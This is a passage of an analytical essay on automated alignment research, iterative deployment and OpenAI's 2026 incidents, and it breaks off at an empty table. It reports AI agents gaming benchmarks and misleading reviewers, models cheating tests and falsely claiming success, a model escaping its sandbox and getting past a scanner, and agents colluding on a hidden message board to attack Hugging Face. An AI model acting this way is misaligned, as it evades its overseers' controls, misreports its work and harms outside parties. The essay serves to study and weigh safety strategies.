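5. The system disqualifies the method if general ability has clearly fallen. Otherwise it posts the score and the code, and all five agents can extend the method or drop it for a better one.

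The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is low when a method does poorly on any one of them. If a method closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark, 30% on another and 1% on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is only 14%. Using several benchmarks was important because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for a single one.

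### What the agents achieved

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing also nearly always did better in open-ended audits, in which another AI model invents new scenarios to provoke the failure. But the improvements were not always large. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

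For comparison, Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to propose their own methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They produced 30 ideas covering seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents were also cheaper than the researchers, at about $4 an hour each in model fees compared with $150 an hour in pay. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the cost of chips, or roughly $6 for each of the 150 or so methods they tried. A researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200 for one idea.

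But the contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had to submit an idea without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly luck. I find it more informative that thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. For these problems, a shortage of human ideas did not hold the agents back. People had already chosen the failures and benchmarks, work that included reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark.

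Monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Some agents built training data to imitate a benchmark, and some tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In another experiment, closer to real use, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. A weaker model had improved a stronger one, but the stronger model was only 2 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about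 six weeks of progress at the recent rate of OpenAI's flagships. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same audit that was used to score its solutions.

The study's main limit is that the agents worked only on failures that somebody could already measure. The researchers did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers now rely on heavily. Their check on general ability was also loose, because it reliably caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

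Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an earlier experiment in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance lost by using the weaker supervisor. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000 in computing costs. But their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

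### Letting each model help align the next

Supporters of automation hope that AI systems will eventually do most alignment research, including on models more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, whose plan relies on this, has argued since 2022 that checking research is easier than producing it, so people can supervise an AI researcher even if it has ideas they would not have had. Joe Carlsmith proposed in 2025 that developers first automate experimental work, which people can check fairly well, and use it to make the more conceptual research safer to automate.

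Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out a version of this plan in order to criticise it. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute. In their version, developers start with an Agent 0 that they have confirmed is not scheming. Agent 0 and human researchers work on aligning the more capable Agent 1, then estimate the chance that they have succeeded. For any agent N, the estimate is:

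P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Bowkis and colleagues call this an overall safety assessment, which could take the form of a safety case. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent 1, which helps assess Agent 2, and so on up to a superintelligence. People hand over more of the research at each step. The plan works only if each agent can do the research needed to align the next, so the gaps between agents have to stay small.

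Errors can also accumulate along the chain. If each assessment has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in five assessments is about 23%.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents that are not scheming could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment, leading developers to release a misaligned system. They set aside the possibilities that an agent sabotages the research or that nobody finds a way to align the next agent.

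### Why the assessment could be confidently wrong

The argument starts with Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear standard of success, while fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a paper implies, do not. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as spotting a bus in a picture, but Bowkis and colleagues worry about those on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

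Alignment research depends on such tasks. Researchers cannot put a powerful AI system in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they measure stand-ins, such as its answers to honesty tests, and judge how much these reveal about the system. Physicists also made errors of judgement, and many believed for decades in an "aether" that carried light until experiments corrected them. With a powerful misaligned system, the correction might come only after deployment, when it could be too late.

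Human researchers face the same difficulty, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' errors would be harder to catch. One is that if developers train agents by rewarding research that people approve of, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Current models already give misleading accounts of their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they usually won't know whether a research problem can be solved.

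Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a file that the model being tested can read, which would reveal the test to the model. Later, agents may rely on concepts that people cannot understand, and reviewers would be unable to find the errors even with plenty of time.

People are unlikely to have plenty of time to review agents' work, because agents produce so much of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that people look at about 50 of them. If agents also begin to design the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that uses it.

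Even if every study is sound, people or agents can combine the results wrongly, for example by treating studies as independent when they share an assumption. Suppose researchers start with a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming. They run ten studies, each certain to give a reassuring result if the agent is not scheming and 50% likely to do so if it is. All ten are reassuring. If the studies are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case every study would be reassuring whether or not the agent was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies that rely on the same assumption would leave it at about 9%.

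Agents may share more assumptions than human researchers do, because copies of one model have the same weights and training. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study tended to converge on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used the same general training technique. This did little harm in that study because it used benchmarks to determine which methods worked. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly to avoid the problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe, so their success does not refute Bowkis and colleagues' argument. That argument does not establish how often serious errors would occur, however, and nobody has measured this.

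### Can better training or oversight prevent these errors?

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies, both unproven. In one, developers would train agents on tasks that people can score and hope the skill carries over to tasks that people cannot score. For instance, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent will learn the wrong thing, and developers will have no direct way to find out.

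The alternative is scalable oversight, in which people use structured help from AI systems to check work that they could not judge alone. In a debate, for example, two agents argue over a piece of research until they reach a single disputed point, which a person then decides. This leaves the person less to judge, but experts may still disagree about the disputed point. Existing methods also lack a good way to recombine many uncertain answers that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten studies.

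Researchers can start testing these remedies now. They could test whether AI assistance lets non-experts judge research that otherwise only an expert could, or whether agents can draw the right conclusions from finished projects too recent to be in their training data. They could also hide errors in a collection of papers and count how many the reviewers find. Another proposal is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check properly.

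### Can people hand over the last step?

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), AI researcher and game theorist Vincent Conitzer discusses recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. He calls full automation of alignment research in this setting "a contradiction in terms". Somebody has to align the system that takes over the research, and that is itself alignment research. Whether that system is aligned is already settled when people start the process and stop contributing to it.

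People could stay involved, but Conitzer doubts that this would help much if the process moves quickly. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that software has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, people will find it hard to overrule a superhuman AI system arguing that its more capable successor is safe.

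Conitzer accepts that help from capable AI is useful, and that some automated alignment process is better than none if developers go ahead anyway. He objects to handing the work over completely, so his argument does not count against using agents to test remedies today. Leike could reply that people need to align only a system about as capable as themselves, which should be easier than aligning a superintelligence. I think this is fair, but it concedes part of Conitzer's point. Automation can leave people with an easier final problem, but they still have to solve it without knowing for certain that they have.

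### How far have companies automated their research?

Nearly all the evidence on this, including every figure in the table, is self-reported by AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the companies' releases patchy and voluntary. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

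| Source and date | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | Agent working time for each human workday in research | 3.1 workdays |
| OpenAI, six months to summer 2026 | Successful 4–8 hour tasks that needed human intervention | Over half |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Staff estimate of their output with AI, compared with none | 4 times (median) |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Share of new code that Claude wrote | Over 80% |
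| Anthropic, through Mint, August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26%, up from under 1% in February |

These figures measure activity more than progress. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays shows how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Anthropic thinks its staff somewhat overestimated their gains. In its index, Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of its research in which Claude works entirely on its own.

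People still choose the problems and decide which results to trust. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what its agents write. But models may be improving at this kind of judgement. Anthropic identified 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, then asked models what they would do next. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so this does not mean that the model has better judgement than people overall.

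### If most of a research cycle ran 50 times faster

Suppose agents take over 80% of a research cycle and do that part 50 times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up, S:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the cycle that speeds up, and s is how many times faster that part runs. With p = 0.8 and s = 50, S is 1 / (0.2 + 0.016), or about 4.6.

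In a four-month (120-day) research cycle, automation shortens one part from 96 days to about 2. The other 24 days, which are people's work, do not change, so the cycle takes about 26 days. Making the agents instant would only reduce this to 24 days. If people instead halved the time their own part takes, the cycle would take about 14 days.

| Share of the cycle that runs 50 times faster | Overall speed-up | Limit with instant agents |
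| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 4.6 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 14.5 times | 20 times |

Nobody has measured how much of alignment research would stay slow under automation. The slow part would include deciding what to measure, waiting for long training runs and deciding whether a result justifies changing a product. Anthropic has already hit a similar limit in software, because Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

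Anthropic's agents also spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Even an agent that worked instantly would shorten such a session by only 20%. Companies partly solve this by having each employee supervise several agents, so some can work while others wait, but human attention then becomes scarce. In NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic*, one engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

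### If capabilities research speeds up too

The same agents can make models more capable, which brings critical capabilities closer. Let T be the time left at the old pace and t the length of a research cycle. If capabilities research runs c times faster, the time left falls to T/c. If alignment research runs a times faster, a cycle takes t/a. The number of cycles that fit is then:

N = (T/c) / (t/a) = (T/t) × (a/c)

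Three years and four-month cycles give nine cycles without automation. The table shows how the number changes.

| Alignment speed-up (a) | Capabilities speed-up (c) | Research cycles (N) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 4.6 | 1 | about 41 |
| 4.6 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 1.9 | 4.6 | fewer than 4 |

If both kinds of research speed up equally, researchers gain no cycles, and there is less time for anything that doesn't speed up, such as passing a law. A three-year forecast that already accounts for AI accelerating research is an estimate of T/c, so dividing it by c again would count the acceleration twice.

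### Is alignment research speeding up more?

The best estimate for capabilities is METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), reported in Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which would put c at about 1.7 for that company. Some employees gave far higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model sped them up by as much as 12 times. METR's estimate is uncertain because its index favours tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement, and because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought best supported its conclusions.

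There seems to be no comparable estimate for alignment research, partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure its progress. Automation may speed it up more than capabilities research, because many remedies take little computing power to test, while capabilities researchers often have to compete for computing power and try their ideas in large training runs.

Anthropic's allocation of computing power provides a little more evidence. Mint reports that during one week in July 2026, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the portion used for work driven by AI. Anthropic's agents may therefore be helping safety work disproportionately. However, one week is a small sample, and a share of computing power does not measure speed. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*,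 also describes this share as going to safety monitoring, which does not necessarily teach researchers how to align the next model.

The main reason to expect a smaller speed-up is that alignment research gets slower and less reliable feedback. Capabilities researchers can usually see at once whether a model solved a problem. Chen and colleagues themselves expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days. At their study's pace, one agent could try about 450 methods in a month, but only ten if each attempt needed a three-day run. OpenAI also warns against assuming that alignment will keep up with capability.

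On this evidence, a could well exceed c for failures that researchers can already measure easily. But c is probably larger for failures that are hard to observe or judge, which are the ones most likely to matter as models approach critical capabilities. Developers can raise a relative to c by giving alignment a larger share of their agents and computing power, though extra computing power would not make human judgement more reliable.

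### Which questions can fast experiments settle?

Fast experiments work well for questions that researchers can study in existing models, with results they can score automatically. Agents can test hundreds of remedies to find the one that best reduces a known failure, and check whether it worsens another. Researchers can also use fast experiments to test the agents, for instance by measuring how often a monitor catches a planted error.

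Past models could partly make up for the shortage of new ones. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict one generation's failures from what researchers knew about the previous one. Researchers could run and score this experiment in days because the failures are already known. But OpenAI has gone through only about three generations since GPT-4, so the system would have very few examples to learn from.

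Until a more capable model exists, researchers cannot learn whether a remedy survives the next change in training methods, or whether a new ability lets a model find a gap in the tests. Even then, they cannot safely test how a system behaves when it has a real opportunity to do irreversible harm.

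## What is the case for learning by iterative deployment?

If researchers can't learn how a new model fails until they have it, a developer can release each model, watch what goes wrong, and apply the lessons to the next. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and has defended it since 2023. The case for it is good when faults show up in ordinary use and do limited damage, but much weaker when a system's first serious failure could be irreversible. OpenAI has partly conceded this.

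### OpenAI's argument

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI proposed deploying less powerful systems first, to minimise situations in which people get only "one shot to get it right". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is generally smarter than humans. OpenAI reasoned that planning without experience would be very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Gradual releases would also let people and governments decide what they wanted from AI while the stakes were fairly low.

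OpenAI's 2025 statement on safety tied this to its view that AGI will arrive gradually. The company had once expected a sudden jump, for which developers could only practise, by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. If progress is gradual, each system can teach them how to make the next one safe. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI capabilities rise continuously.
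2. Each system therefore resembles the next closely enough for lessons to carry over.
3. Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
4. Gradual releases give society time to adapt.
5. Deployment therefore aids safety.

The first four steps are empirical claims. The fifth also needs a judgement that the lessons are worth whatever harm and risk the release causes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index supports the first step, since the best score has climbed fairly steadily apart from an acceleration in 2024. But an average over many tests can rise smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, o1 and OpenAI's Deep Research tool as plausible cases where new kinds of use suddenly became possible.

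The second step doesn't follow from the first, because a finding can fail to carry over without any jump in capability. This happened with the finding about models' control over their written reasoning.

The third step has the best support. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had thought its behavior seemed off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and added sycophancy to its pre-release checks. Still, developers can learn some of these lessons without releasing anything, as OpenAI's simulated conversations showed for calculator hacking.

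OpenAI's two statements include no measure of how fast society adapts. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI has been putting out frontier releases about every two months.

Releases can also reduce the time available for research. Mowshowitz argues that ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a huge increase in spending on AI and turned OpenAI into a product company. If that spending brought critical capabilities closer, it left time for fewer research cycles, and that loss has to be weighed against the lessons from ChatGPT. OpenAI's 2023 statement itself lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment.

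### What OpenAI concedes

OpenAI calls earlier lessons "useful but not definitive" and warns against assuming that present training methods will produce aligned models by default. In 2023 it said that the balance of benefits and harms could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. It also expected that a transition that began slowly would probably be fast in its final stages, and that a slower one would be easier to make safe.

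In its 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledges that the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even relative to their benefits. It would probably test such models in secure settings while looking for ways to reduce the risk. It might then give them only to trusted users, or release something the AI had made, such as software, without releasing the AI itself.

These restrictions are sensible, but they mean that OpenAI learns less from deployment about the models it considers most dangerous. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. OpenAI would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A public product with 10 million conversations a day would reach that number in under an hour, while 1,000 trusted users who each had 20 conversations a day would need 15 days. Those users might never see the fault if it arises only in a kind of work that none of them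 does.

### Anthropic's bumpers

Developers can also iterate before release, as Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes for early AGI, meaning systems about as capable as human experts in at least some key fields. Its author doubts that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time to predict whether a given attempt will work, and would focus on catching the attempts that fail.

The developer starts with a pretrained model and trains it to be helpful, honest and harmless. At several points, auditors examine the model with many methods, such as studying its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, researchers look for the cause, perhaps a flawed reward or a batch of badly labelled data. They rewind the post-training as far as necessary, remove the cause, train again and repeat the checks. If the same failures keep coming back, they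 change plans. Once no check finds a problem, the developer begins to use and release the model, while monitoring it and retraining it if necessary.

Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. It tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found that they were gaming coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by changing the training.

Under iterative deployment, users encounter a failure and the developer corrects it in the next release, whereas with bumpers the developer usually finds the failure first and corrects the same model. The developer can repeat this research cycle many times within one model generation before anyone outside the company is exposed. But the checks can reveal only what they are built to detect, and OpenAI's checks did not stop the GPT-4o update.

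The proposal assumes that the loop will end after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model which then passes is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic's author thinks half a dozen well-built checks would be enough for early AGI, because a model would have to evade all of them. If six independent checks each missed half of all misaligned models, only 1 in 64 (1.6%) would pass them all. That figure depends heavily on the checks being independent. If 5% of misaligned models could recognise every test and behave well throughout, about 6.5% would get through.

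Repeated retraining creates another problem. Let q be the chance that one round of training produces an aligned model, and m the chance that the checks miss a misaligned one. If the checks never reject an aligned model, then:

P(misaligned, given that it passed) = (1 − q)m / ((1 − q)m + q)

The table takes m to be 1%.

| Chance that one round produces an aligned model (q) | Average rounds before a model passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
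| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The checks are equally good in every row, but when aligned models are rare, a larger share of the models that pass are misaligned ones that the checks missed. A long run of failed rounds is thus a reason to distrust the model that finally passes. The table is pessimistic about q, which should rise as researchers learn from each failure, but optimistic about m, which may rise too if repeated retraining selects for models that evade the checks.

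The essay acknowledges this danger. It warns that a handful of rounds could lead to failure if a developer has only two or three checks and some bad luck. With excellent versions of all the checks, it says, a developer could plausibly run the loop thousands of times without weakening them much. But a developer that needed thousands of rounds would have learned that its training almost never produces an aligned model. It could trust the model that passed only if the checks missed far fewer than one misaligned model in a thousand.

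One proposal, from an author at Anthropic, is to test the checks by having researchers who know all of them try to build a misaligned model that still passes. If they succeed, the checks need work, but if they fail, that is only weak evidence of safety, because they can try only a few of the many ways a model might be misaligned.

The author expects the proposal to work less well for systems that reason much better than people, because the loop would be less likely to end and a pass would be less trustworthy. The author hopes that early AGI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then, but relying on them would bring back the difficulty of judging whether their work is right.

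### Is continuous progress slow enough?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a reply to OpenAI's 2025 statement. The reply, which speaks only for its author, points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the past trend, however steep. OpenAI itself expects a future more different from today than today is from the 1500s, and expects the transformation to start within a few years. Being able to predict such a change would not make it manageable.

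Suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, in line with recent estimates. The curve has no jumps, yet tasks become about 500 times as long in three years. If a developer releases a model every two months, each model can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long as the previous model could. With 13 months between releases, the factor is about 9.5, and with 29 months it is about 150. Task length is only a rough stand-in for how different two models are, but the size of the step between them depends on the pace of release as well as the shape of the curve.

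Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that OpenAI's successive systems would always be that similar (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

Frequent releases, which OpenAI could cite in reply, leave too little time to learn between them if a research cycle takes four months. The developer would ship at least one more model with the same fault before it could apply the lesson from the first. Waiting longer between releases would leave time to learn but make each step in capability bigger. A developer can have both small steps and time between them only if capabilities rise more slowly. Altman has pointed to faster improvements between successive models, according to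 Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

The MIRI author also objects that OpenAI's 2025 statement leaves out a warning the company gave in 2023. OpenAI wrote then that people won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. If that is right, lessons from models that people could supervise could stop applying once people can no longer judge a model's work, even if capabilities have risen smoothly up to that point.

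OpenAI's plan also relies on more capable AI to help align superintelligence, an approach the company says is "not yet proven". A MIRI author replies that nobody knows whether AI will be able to solve alignment before it can cause a global catastrophe, or whether those two levels of capability meaningfully differ. OpenAI promises to revise its approach as evidence comes in, which is a fair answer if that evidence comes from a system too weak to do irreversible harm.

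The deeper disagreement is over what to do if understanding takes longer than the time available. The MIRI author thinks theory and past observation already count as evidence, and that scientists have no duty to run an experiment they think is likely to kill everyone, so AI companies should stop racing to build superintelligence. The Anthropic author agrees that a proper understanding could take many years, but thinks safety researchers can't count on having that long because of competition and weak regulation. The MIRI author's position will be more persuasive to someone who believes a slowdown is possible than to someone who takes the race as given, who will look instead for the best available form of trial and error.

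### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI's critics and defenders also disagree about an early example, the staged release of GPT-2. The company announced the model in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It withheld the others because it feared people would use them for fake news, impersonation and spam, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

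With the last release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far but admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. It had also found that text from larger models was harder to identify as machine-written, and it expected this trend to continue.

OpenAI's 2025 statement presents GPT-2 as an example of its old approach, which was to treat weak systems with outsized caution because it expected a sudden jump in AI progress. Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, worked there during the release and disputes this. Nolan quotes him saying that none of the caution was based on expecting such a jump, and that OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. By his account, GPT-2 was an early case of iterative deployment.

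The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. According to the paper on the release, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, one reason for the delay was to use findings from smaller models to guide decisions about larger ones. In August 2019 OpenAI said that misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan for the largest version. OpenAI's account has some support too. Jack Clark, then its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that people building AGI would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. So GPT-2 was partly practice for AGI, but people can practise for something they expect to arrive gradually.

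The example is weak evidence for iterative deployment. The four versions were different sizes of one design, which is about the easiest case for lessons to carry over from one version to the next. Since OpenAI saw no serious misuse, the episode also didn't test whether the company could find a dangerous failure and correct it in time.

Brundage argues that the history affects the burden of proof, because if OpenAI treats its caution in 2019 as a mistake, its staff may come to need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they delay a release. Mowshowitz adds that the concerns look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of releasing in stages was to find out while OpenAI could still stop. The 2025 statement does contain a reply, which is that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But with so few model generations to learn from, the evidence will often be too thin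 to show either that the next model is dangerous or that it is safe, and the decision will then depend on which of the two someone has to prove.

OpenAI has since accepted more of that burden. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and says they are unlikely to be as rigorous as those in aviation, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That reason is hard to reconcile with the claim that each system resembles the next. Two months later, OpenAI proposed that the criteria for passing the first shared capability threshold should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

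Altman still supports the original strategy. In November 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, he called the incidents lessons and said that contact with reality was the only way the company knew to make AI safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that he said at the same event that it would be very bad if the world and AI companies treated the next four years like the last four.

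### Four conditions for learning from failure

Iterative deployment can make AI safer if failures are visible, small enough to survive, corrected before the next deployment, and informative about the next model.

GPT-4o's flattery was easy to notice because users could read it in the model's replies. A model that quietly weakened security code might show no sign of it for months, and a model that hid its aims might show none until it acted on them, so a lack of reported failures is reassuring only about failures that someone would have noticed.

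Whether people can survive a failure depends partly on how the developer deploys the model. Mowshowitz thinks developers can be bolder with closed deployment, in which they keep the weights and can withdraw the model. Stability AI tried to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days after the first hosted version appeared, and the company could no longer withdraw it. A closed model can still do permanent damage before anyone switches it off.

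For iterative deployment to work, developers have to correct the next model before it can do worse harm. They need to know what caused the problem, have enough time to retrain, and be willing to hold back a product while competitors release theirs. A change that only hides the symptom might pass the tests, but it wouldn't help the people who need the problem fixed.

The last condition is the hardest to check in advance. OpenAI could turn one case of sycophancy into a test for later models because flattery looks much the same from one chatbot to the next. But the company could not have learned from a chatbot how hundreds of agents would behave when they found a way to exchange messages.

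Mowshowitz currently supports iterative deployment, provided that developers also use it to work out when to stop. That would mean checking the four conditions before each release and withholding the model if any of them no longer held. He thinks safety methods will quite likely stop working at about the same time as failures become far more dangerous, because greater capability helps cause both. All four conditions could then hold for many releases before several fail at once.

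## What did the failures of 2026 show about iterative deployment?

Three failures at OpenAI in 2026 tested iterative deployment much harder than GPT-2 had. Staff caught the first during limited use inside the company. They saw signs of the second for weeks but didn't stop it, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. They caught the third shortly before a release. OpenAI recovered from all three, but the worst happened during testing of a model it never meant to release.

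### A model that kept trying

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and gave staff limited, monitored access to it. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction. OpenAI's tests had not shown that this model would behave differently.

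OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in use, the model often kept trying when blocked. One evaluation required it to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post the results only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark the task was based on were to post results on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. In another case, it got past a scanner that had blocked it from retrieving other systems' private solutions, and it openly wrote that it was doing so.

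OpenAI paused access to the model. Its account gives no dates for the failures or the pause, so outsiders can't tell how quickly staff noticed. The researchers turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions on long tasks, which it had been bad at. They also built a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

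OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed command would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so the low-severity rating was partly due to luck.

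OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account on 20 July. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode supports the claim that use reveals failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the correction worked, because OpenAI gave no rates and the replays could not reproduce the original situations exactly. The correction also could not undo everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it.

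An OpenAI employee argued that taking a popular system offline, even though this hurt the company's own research, was a good sign for safety. Mowshowitz agreed in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that the pause was right, but thought the company was treating symptoms. He wrote that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that if they only patch each case they are "sitting on a time bomb". The underlying problem was that the model would go beyond its restrictions to finish a task. On the day OpenAI published its account, its security staff found evidence that other agents had been doing the same on a far larger scale.

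### Weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers, while taking a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent must break into software through a particular flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It had tested the sandboxes and expected them to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another.

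No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could leave messages for one another on a shared software service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They took control of parts of its production systems and copied some private data and code.

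The agents gained nothing from the attack. Most of them already had the answers they needed, but believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, according to Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table follows OpenAI's August technical report.

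| Date | Warning | Response |
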